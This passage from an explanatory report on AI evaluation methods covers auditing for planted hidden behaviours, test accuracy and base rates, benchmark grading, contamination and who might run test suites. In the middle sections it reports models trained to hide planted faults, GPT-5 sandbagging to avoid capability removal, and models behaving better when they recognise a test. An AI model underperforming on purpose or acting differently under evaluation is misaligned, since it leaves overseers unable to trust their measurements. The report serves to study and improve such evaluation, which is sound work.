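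These averages hide large differences between behaviours. One planted fault is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting, but with one of the other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on two versions of the model. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing program, it detected too much deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17. But it detected another behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in only 37 of 64, down from 60. A suite should therefore report a hit rate for each behaviour.

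The scoring is generous because only one of the ten guesses has to be right. An auditor that knew the 14 behaviours could succeed 71% of the time by naming ten at random, so anyone who reuses the collection has to keep the list from the auditor.

The main results are also only hit rates, so they don't show how often the agent would accuse a model with no planted fault. This is a concern because one tool, which altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, often led them to confess to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

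A common objection is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this, citing evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an accidental fault might be spread more widely. Their results also show how much the method of planting matters. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with an accidental fault.

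Planted faults could also be harder to find than accidental ones, because the researchers trained these models not to admit their behaviour, while an accidental fault might be obvious. If planted faults are usually easier to find, though, the collection is better for identifying bad tests than for confirming good ones. A test that misses most planted faults gives little reassurance about a new model, but even a test that finds them all might miss an accidental fault.

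### What a positive result means

Suppose developers submit 1,000 versions of their models to a test for hidden deception, and 20 of them (2%) have the fault. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the faulty versions, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it clears 95% of the sound ones. It flags 18 of the 20 faulty versions, but also 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged versions (27%) have the fault.

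In general, if p is the share of versions with the fault,

chance that a positive result is right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The same test gives very different results when the fault is more common:

| Versions with the fault | Faulty versions flagged | Sound versions flagged | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
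| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 9.5% |

For a rare fault, reducing false alarms makes positive results much more reliable than catching the last few faulty versions would. If 2% of versions are faulty, raising the sensitivity to 100% would make 29% of positive results correct, while raising the specificity to 99% instead would make about 65% correct. The lack of false-alarm rates in collections like AuditBench is therefore a serious gap.

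Measuring specificity takes many sound models. If a test raises no false alarms on 60 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. If 2% of models are faulty, anywhere from 27% to 100% of the test's positive results could then be correct. It is also hard to confirm that a model is sound. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults that Llama already had, so their agent could report a real fault and still be marked wrong because nobody had planted it.

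A positive result should therefore usually lead to another test before any sanction. If a second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 87% of the versions that fail both will have the fault. Nobody knows p for deception in real models, so a suite should publish its tests' sensitivity and specificity and let readers try several values of p.

### Grades relative to a reference system

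Evaluators can compare a model's safety with that of other models instead of measuring it in absolute terms. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of this kind from MLCommons. It tests whether chatbots respond unacceptably to requests in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. According to MLCommons, the official test uses 12,000 private prompts in each language, and developers can practise on another 12,000 public ones. A group of AI models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's written standard.

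AILuminate takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems and uses the worse of their scores as its reference. Accessible systems have relatively open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and fewer than 15 billion of them. A system's grade depends on its share of violating responses divided by the reference's share, except for the top grade, which has a fixed limit. The last two columns apply these rules to two invented reference scores.

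| Grade | Rule | Violations allowed if the reference has 2% | Violations allowed if the reference has 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's share | Up to 1% | Up to 0.25% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 1–3% | 0.25–0.75% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times | 3–6% | 0.75–1.5% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more | 1.5% or more |

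A chatbot with 0.9% violations would be graded Very Good against the first reference and Fair against the second, without any change in its behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues intend the standard to rise as the accessible systems improve. A rising standard helps a buyer who wants to know whether a product is competitive today, but a comparison over several years needs the percentages as well as the grades.

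MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rated four of 15 systems from 2024 Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Mistral Large was Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output, so the grade applies to the whole system, not just the model. MLCommons warns that a good grade means a system's risk is similar to or lower than the reference's, not that the system is free of risk. If every available chatbot were dangerous, the least dangerous ones would still get good grades.

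The grades don't predict how often a product causes harm either, because the prompts are artificial and each test consists of one request and one response. The tests also assume a user with limited skill. Ghosh and colleagues say an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher share of unsafe responses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a draft version of AILuminate that includes deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards. Nearly every system scored lower on that version, in some cases by a full grade or more.

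Mistakes by the AI judges also affect the grades. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference's score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on the grades. This is partly true, but adding the same false alarms to both scores also pulls their ratio towards 1.

Suppose a chatbot really violates the standard in 0.8% of its responses and the reference does in 2%. The ratio is 0.4, so the chatbot should be graded Very Good. If the judges catch every violation but also flag 2% of acceptable responses, the measured shares are about 2.8% and 4.0%. The ratio rises to 0.7, and the chatbot is graded Good. Even a chatbot with no violations would have a measured share of 2%, just over half the reference's, and would also be graded Good. A suite that graded models this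 way would need to publish the judges' error rates.

### A controlled study with people

For some kinds of harm, researchers can measure an outcome directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

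The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models may still help despite this result. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the interval allows a rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%. Suppose a developer has promised to restrict any model that doubles novices' success, as the invented Developer B did earlier. A doubling lies well inside the interval, so the developer couldn't use this trial to decide whether to act.

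The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Beyond the main outcome, Hong and colleagues found the clearest difference in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, they combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance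 that it helps at all. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for these people and these models.

The trial is a useful check on cheaper tests because it showed that high benchmark scores don't guarantee that a novice using AI will succeed. The researchers chose the models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, where the best models now outperform experts, yet the novices with AI gained little that the trial could measure. They often failed to get accurate answers for the hardest task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

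The trial can't show which developer's model is riskier, though, because participants could switch between the three companies' models. It also can't show whether models with higher scores help people more. Researchers would need separate groups using models with different scores to test that, and each group might need hundreds of people. This trial alone took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

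Its results also go out of date quickly. New models came out during the eight weeks, and the participants started using them. Hong and colleagues say that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since newer models, better tools or more practised users could increase the benefit.

### Behaviour and incidents in real use

Records of real use come closest to what people want a safety test to predict. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That is a rise of 55%, but the number of reports depends on three things:

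reported incidents = incidents per use × amount of use × share of incidents reported

The database provides only the number of reported incidents. Suppose a search turns up 30 incidents for Developer A's chatbot over 3 billion conversations, and 10 for Developer B's over 500 million. A has more reported incidents but a lower rate, at 10 per billion conversations compared with B's 20. If people report only half of A's incidents and all of B's, the true rates are equal. Developers could publish how much their chatbots are used, but the share of incidents that people report is much harder to find out.

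AI incident databases that use different methods get very different totals. Human editors review every case in the AI Incident Database, and Stanford HAI notes that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent events. The OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI also reports a business survey in which 8% of organisations had AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, though the affected organisations reported more incidents each in 2025.

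Many incidents are also hard to trace to a particular model. When xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, everyone could see which system had written them. The same report describes fraudsters who copied a bankrupt retailer's website, probably with AI tools, but their victims could not know which ones. A model that misbehaves in public will therefore have more incidents attributed to it than one that helps people commit fraud in private.

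Incidents are better for finding a test's misses than for estimating its accuracy. If a model passes a test for hateful language and then produces some for ordinary users, the evaluators know the test missed something, but they learn much less from a lack of incidents.

Developers can avoid part of the reporting problem by using their own records. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations representative of recent use of GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final response to each. Software then labelled the responses. Because OpenAI knew the total number of responses, it could estimate how often each label applied. It used the same method on its staff's work with coding agents. There, GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than the earlier model in most categories, with no evidence of severe cases, according to the OpenAI system card.

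OpenAI calls these estimates imperfect because the way people use its models changes over time and the original circumstances are hard to reconstruct. Replacing only the final response also misses problems that build up over a long conversation. The estimates can also miss very rare behaviour. If none of 100,000 responses is deceptive, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 deceptive responses in 100 million conversations. Since companies have different customers, their rates would be comparable only if their models responded to the same conversations.

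### When the model recognises the test

All these checks are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms because a high score would conflict with some objective. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 sandbagged in tests to avoid having capabilities removed.

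In Apollo's later tests, GPT-5.5 could also infer that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still scored 99.6% on one task where it had an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

However, GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples with the incentive, compared with 0% without it. Some of the reasoning described the task as a test for sandbagging. The model may have lost the tendency that Apollo found in GPT-5, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

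Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all of those came from the 48% of samples without clear signs that the model recognised the test, it was right in at least 99.2% of that group. Recognition that shows up in the written reasoning therefore can't explain the good result. But a model could recognise a test without writing about it, and Apollo's measure would miss that.

Test recognition can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each deceive the user in 20% of cases when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the first recognises 10% of the tests and the second 50%, the first will deceive the evaluator in 18% of cases and the second in 10%. The second will look more honest, though both would behave the same way with real users. In Apollo's evaluations, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed clear signs of recognition, compared with 17.3% for an early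 version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. A suite should publish these rates beside the safety scores, and report the scores separately for samples with and without signs of recognition.

Some substitutes are more exposed to this problem than others. The novices in the biology trial were doing real laboratory work and asking real questions, so their conversations gave the models few signs of a test. The same is true of genuine user conversations. AILuminate's artificial prompts are easier to recognise as tests. A test's hit rate on models with planted behaviours applies to a new model only if the new model recognises the test about as often as those models did.

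In the example with 1,000 versions, suppose half of the 20 faulty ones recognise the test and behave well. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, so the test catches nine of them and clears 11. The chance that a cleared version is faulty rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, more than five times as high. The evaluators would still quote a sensitivity of 90%, because they measured it on planted models that didn't recognise the test.

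## How can a suite stay valid once developers prepare for it?

If a suite's tasks and code are public, anyone can check a score or find a faulty test. Developers can also train on the tasks, and a high score is then weaker evidence of how the model would do on other tasks. Maintainers can publish some tasks, hide others and replace tasks over time, but hidden tasks are harder to check, and replacing tasks makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

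### Three reasons for a higher score

A model's score may rise because of contamination, because the model was trained on the skill, or because its developer reports only favourable results. Only training on the skill makes the model better at the work, and that improvement may be narrow.

Much of the practice developers give their models is legitimate. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics because programs can check the solutions automatically. A model that has practised on thousands of software repairs outside the test should be better at repairing software. But the repairs in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and a model that practised mainly on those projects might improve much less elsewhere.

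A developer can also select results without changing the model, by running one test several times, or several different benchmarks, and publishing the best scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores in developers' reports may be cherry-picked, so it adds its own test results and those from independent leaderboards, whose operators publish scores whatever the outcome.

| What the developer did | Published tasks | Hidden tasks of the same kind | Other work that needs the skill |
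|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the published answers | Higher | Little change | Little change |
| Practised on the same format and projects | Higher | Higher | Little change |
| Practised the skill broadly | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Reported the best of several runs | Higher, but lower again on a repeat | No change | No change |

### How OpenAI looked for contamination

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question other models about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, correct fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out information about the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could change its approach after every answer and write the opening words of the other model's reply.

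After each of GPT-5's questions, another model judged how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 might have revealed the answer in its questions, so another judge checked every strong case for leaks. OpenAI staff read the strong examples that the company published.

Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for one repair and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and repair from only the task's number, including a new rule for valid usernames.

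This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were contaminated. The method also misses anything a model has learnt from a task but can't recite.

It also doesn't show where the models saw the repairs. Django's public code contains the repaired login function, so a model could learn it without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI recommends putting passwords on benchmark files and using canary strings, unusual pieces of text that developers can search for to filter a benchmark out of their training data. Both measures help keep copies of the benchmark out of training data, but neither keeps out Django's own code.

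The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. The public scores alone can't show how much of that rise came from better models and how much from preparation for the test.

### Public, semi-private and sequestered items

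A suite can divide its tasks by who gets to see them. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them. The evaluator doesn't publish the semi-private tasks but sends them to the developer's servers during a test, so the developer could keep a copy. With sequestered tasks, the evaluator runs the model where the developer can't see them.

A host's promise not to keep data gives semi-private items some protection. When METR tests an openly available model on its private tasks, it uses only hosts that support "zero data retention", meaning they don't store the requests. An evaluator has to trust the host to keep that promise.

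SWE-bench Pro also has hidden tasks. According to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, it has 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial software projects, which leaves 1,134 outside the public set. Hiding a task doesn't help much if its answer is already on the internet, so the safest items are new ones written in private. OpenAI says experts privately write the tasks for its GDPval benchmark and trained reviewers grade the work, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

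Evaluators can use hidden items to test for contamination. Suppose a suite's authors write 700 tasks, choose 200 at random to keep hidden and publish the other 500. The two sets should be about equally hard. If a model solves 80% of the public tasks and 70% of the hidden ones, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points, so a ten-point gap is unlikely to be chance. If the model always solves the tasks it has memorised and solves 70% of the others, it has memorised about a third of the public set, because 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8.

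Hidden tasks written later than the public ones may simply be harder. To estimate how much harder, the evaluator needs a comparison model whose training ended before the public tasks came out. If the tested model scores ten points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones, and the comparison model drops from 60% to 55%, about half of the ten-point gap probably comes from difficulty.

The evaluator should run the public and hidden tasks in the same way, because a developer that reports its best public run creates a gap between the scores without any contamination. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the test is clean, because if the hidden tasks leak too, both scores go up and the gap disappears.

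Developers can also adapt to hidden tasks by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the best. Chance pushes the best score up, as it does when the best of several harnesses is chosen. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary independently by about two points, the highest will average about three points above their true level. Whoever runs a suite should therefore limit submissions and publish every score. METR avoids a similar problem by choosing the harness on a small development set of tasks, then running the model on a larger, separate test set.

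### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The US standards institute NIST has built a public programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), around sequestered test items. NIST announced it on 27 July 2026 and scheduled testing to begin in August. The first three tests all use images. *AITE Overview* describes the tasks, and *AITE Test Results* gives scores for an openly available model from 2025, labelled "Example Model 1".

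| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Example Model 1, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | Give the probability that a measurement image shows one dot, two dots or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | Decide whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
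| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

These were the only results on the page in mid-August. Example Model 1's genome score is poor, worse than that of a model that gave the same answer every time. Such a model would score 0.5, because the measure gives equal weight to the rates of false alarms and misses.

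The quantum dot score of 0.27 is harder to interpret. If the experts are always certain which state is right, a model that gives each of the three states a probability of one-third every time has an error of 0.22 if the measure averages the squared errors over the states, and 0.67 if it adds them. Readers need the test plan to know whether 0.27 is better or worse than this uninformed guess, so NIST is right to publish the plans even though it hides the data.

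Anybody can submit a model that works with NIST's software interface, provided they accept the evaluation plan and a participation agreement. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. Outside organisations can also supply tests, as long as nobody else has access to their data. NIST posts the results for every submitted system under the submitting organisation's name, which makes it harder to hide a bad result, although a developer that expects to do badly can still choose not to submit.

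The programme has four phases. In the first, NIST accepts very few new tests and models while it works out its procedures with outside partners. The second phase adds more kinds of task, the third adds many more tests and models, and the fourth continues that growth. NIST wants to eventually have hundreds of tasks and fully automated testing, but the road map gives no dates.

The results so far provide little evidence about AI models in general. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though some generalisation might become possible with many more datasets. Sequestering the images prevents a model from memorising them, but the three tasks are still too narrow to represent broader performance.

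### What can be public when the tasks are secret?

Most of the calculation specification can be public, including the budgets, the number of attempts and the rules for refusals and crashes. The scoring code can be public too if the answers are in a separate file. NIST's challenge for AI-written code gives participants scoring software and a sample output, which is a short test that checks, among other things, that a program adds 2 and 3 correctly. Developers can use material like this to fix formatting mistakes before the real test, so the score depends less on whether the model happened to use the right format.

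The sample items should come from the same random selection as the hidden ones. If the samples are easier, developers will expect higher scores than they get, and the gap between scores on public and hidden items will look like contamination.

The evaluator can also publish statistics for each numbered item, such as each model's success rate and the time people needed. METR publishes its analysis code and data while keeping some tasks private. Outsiders can then test the calculation, as ErnestScribbler did by treating METR's human times as uncertain, but they can't check whether a private task is fair.

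Secrecy has a serious drawback, because people found many of the faults in SWE-bench tasks by reading the tasks and their tests. An evaluator who keeps items secret should let independent reviewers read them, and should publish the items after retiring them. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden files at the start. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. When the items become public, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the evaluator hasn't altered them since.

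### Tasks that are too dangerous to publish

Some tasks can't become public even after a suite stops using them. A question about making a nerve agent, with its marking scheme, may be as useful to an attacker in ten years as it is today. A software exploit, by contrast, becomes much less useful once most people have installed the patch.

For the permanently dangerous tasks, the public could see the general method, the scoring code and harmless sample items in the same format. But publishing scores for each step of making a weapon would let an attacker see which model helped most with the hardest step. A single score for the whole field would reveal less but make mistakes harder to find, so approved reviewers would have to check the details.

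The tasks also need secure storage. NIST says AITE can use data "where public distribution is undesired", and NIST intends to make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data. Highly dangerous material may need stronger protection.

Preparation can affect a safety test in the opposite direction from a coding test. A developer that knows the harmful requests in a test can train its model to refuse those and little else. Suppose a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to 1% of the public requests and 4% of the hidden ones. The hidden result better predicts how the chatbot will answer new requests, and a suite with only public requests would understate the rate of unacceptable answers by three-quarters. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well on both sets, so a small gap between them is weaker evidence that the results are valid than it would be on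 a coding test.

### How METR replaced its tasks and software

Even a well-protected test eventually becomes too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to this test, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of the updated and removed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with the UK institute's Inspect.

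METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
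| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's in the old version and 59 times in the new one. A reader who combined GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would get a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both versions. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

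METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both software packages, which helps to separate the two changes. These are the horizons for o3, in minutes:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

Changing the software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised o3's horizon with either software package. The margins of error are wide, but a comparison of individual task scores confirmed that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all four combinations of software and tasks gave horizons between 56 and 59 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the new tasks and to chance.

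The new version had twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", and another update with much longer tasks followed in November.

Scores can also change when the tasks stay the same. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting's regularization, a step that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR used the label "Time Horizon 1.1" both before and after the correction. A suite should get a new version number whenever a change could affect scores, including a change to the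 analysis code.

The suite's rules should also state in advance when maintainers must retire an item. Possible reasons are a leak, a confirmed fault, or a success rate above 95% for all the leading models. If the maintainers decided only after seeing the latest scores, they could favour one developer without meaning to.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

METR could compare its two versions because it ran some models on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to many benchmarks. It combines 41 of them into one scale by comparing their difficulty wherever the same models have taken more than one, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

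expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

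The expected score depends only on the difference between C and D, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose Model A scores 73% on an old test and Model B scores 50% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. Model A's capability is then 10 points above the old test's difficulty, and Model B's capability equals the new test's difficulty. We can't tell which model is better, because we could add the same number of points to both B's capability and the new test's difficulty and the formula would predict the same scores.

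Suppose A also takes the new test and scores 27%. That puts A 10 points below the new test's difficulty, so B is 10 points ahead of A, and the new test is 20 points harder than the old one.

In practice, nobody knows the new test's slope in advance either. If it were 0.2, A's 27% would put it only five points below the difficulty, and B's lead would be five points. Finding both the slope and the difficulty requires at least two models of different capability that have taken both tests. More models are better because each score varies somewhat by chance. The models should also have middling scores, since a very wide range of capabilities leads to scores near 0% or 100%. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

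A contaminated model is a poor link between tests. If A had memorised some of the old answers and scored 88% on the old test instead of 73%, it would appear to be 20 points above that test's difficulty. The new test would then seem 30 points harder than the old one, and B would get 10 points too many even if it had memorised nothing. At the index's launch, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 10-point error would correspond to roughly a fourfold difference in time horizon. Linking the tests through many shared models would reduce the error, unless most of them were contaminated too.

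*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that the formula also assumes a single number can describe a model's capability. A model that is excellent at one specialised task may get a low index value. Epoch therefore calculates separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity where it has enough results. A diagnostic suite would also need a separate scale for each skill, with enough models in common on each one.

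The evaluator has to test older models on the new tasks before their developers withdraw them. METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their time horizons from the old tasks with the new results to estimate the trend since 2019. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but the early part of the trend still depends on the old tasks.

Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds results, so a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. Anyone who quotes a value should give its date.

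## Who would run the suite, and would developers take part?

Someone has to store a suite's hidden tasks, retire the faulty ones and decide when a change needs a new version number. The same organisation could run the tests or leave that to others. By late 2026, leading American developers were letting outsiders examine their models and safety work. However, each agreement they announced dealt with risks at one company rather than comparisons between companies, and the terms varied between evaluators.

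### Four possible operators

| Who runs the tests | Independence | Access to models | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, with shared code | Low | Complete | Low, because they have the staff and computers | Fast, even during development |
| Independent evaluators | Higher, depending on who pays them | Whatever the developer agrees to | Moderate, and someone has to fund it | Depends on when they get the model |
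| A government institute | High towards developers, lower towards politicians | Often good, and it can use secret information | Falls on taxpayers | Depends on its staff numbers |
| An industry body | Low to moderate, because members fund it | Can be a condition of membership | Members share it | Slow to agree on rules, faster afterwards |

Developers could start running the suite soonest, and shared code would stop them from calculating scores differently, but they would still decide which runs to submit. An outside evaluator could discourage cheating by repeating some of the tests. If a developer submits 20 results and inflates one, an evaluator who repeats four at random has a 20% chance of picking the inflated result. If the developer inflates five, the chance of picking at least one is 72%. Because random checks are likely to miss a single inflated result, the evaluator should always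 repeat the results that matter most for a release.

Independent evaluators can keep tasks hidden from developers and have less reason to want a particular score. But they need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a developer embarrassed by a published result may refuse them access to its next model.

Government institutes can work with secret information about weapons. CAISI already receives models with reduced safeguards, and NIST's sequestered programme and the joint exercises between institutes show that public bodies can run common tests. But the public can't use scores to compare models unless they are published, and the White House announced its framework for testing hacking capabilities without disclosing the metrics.

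An industry body could require every member to have its models tested with the suite, but the members would then help write the tests for their own models.

Several organisations could split the work. Developers could run the cheap automated tests, independent evaluators could repeat a sample of them and run the long agent tasks, and a government institute could run the weapons-related tests. A separate body could maintain the specification. This seems better than giving the whole suite to any one of the four, because the people who set the pass marks wouldn't have a model of their own being tested.

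### Testing in the week before release

Benjamin Arnav, who documented the differences between developers' SWE-bench Verified scores, proposed a remedy in 2026. At least a week before a release, the developer would give an outside evaluator access to a nearly final version of the model and say which tests it wanted. The evaluator would run them by a standard method and commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the developer preferred its own harness, the evaluator would also run the tests with that harness and report both scores.

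Arnav would like several non-profit evaluators, each with its own speciality, such as coding or biosecurity. Companies, governments and donors would fund them, so that no evaluator depended on one source of money, and companies would have no seats on their boards. Developers could also hand over their private tests for use on rivals' models. Sharing tests may be the most valuable part of the proposal for safety, because each developer now chooses its own safety tests.

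A week is enough time for automated tests but not much else. Developers would probably have to share a model more than a month early if it needed all three tiers of the UK institute's pilot.

If developers chose the tests, they could avoid the ones they expect to do badly on. A compulsory core set of tests would prevent this, as long as the evaluator published the results even if the developer postponed its launch.

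The version that the evaluator tests also has to match the one that customers get, which Arnav admits is hard to verify. The evaluator could check by repeating the test after launch with the same safeguards. In the earlier example of a 500-task benchmark, a three-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance and would suggest that the developer had changed the model or its settings. Comparing results task by task could reveal some changes that leave the total score the same.

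Until such evaluators exist, Arnav suggests that developers agree on methods for public benchmarks, apply them to current and older models, and sign a joint report. This would require no new organisation, but developers would still be evaluating their own models.

### Crash tests and financial audits

Arnav cites Euro NCAP, which has published standardised crash ratings for new cars since 1997, as one precedent. Manufacturers volunteer because good ratings sell cars. At first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has since updated its tests repeatedly, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

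The crash-rating precedent fits a coding benchmark better than a test of dangerous capabilities. Car buyers can use a crash rating to judge how well a car will protect them, so they have a reason to pay for a safer one. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the victims will mostly be people who never bought the model, and few customers would switch coding assistants to prevent that. A tester can also buy a car from a dealer and crash the same product that customers drive, but a developer can change a model on its servers the day after a test.

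Financial auditing is a closer comparison, because companies once reported their results by their own methods. The United States established common accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after more scandals, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee audits. A calculation specification could make AI scores comparable, as accounting rules do for profits. But AI evaluators have to make the measurements themselves, with methods that are still changing, while financial auditors mostly check a company's existing records using rules that have had decades to settle. Companies also normally pay their own auditors, so copying this system would introduce a conflict of interest.

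### Why a developer might volunteer

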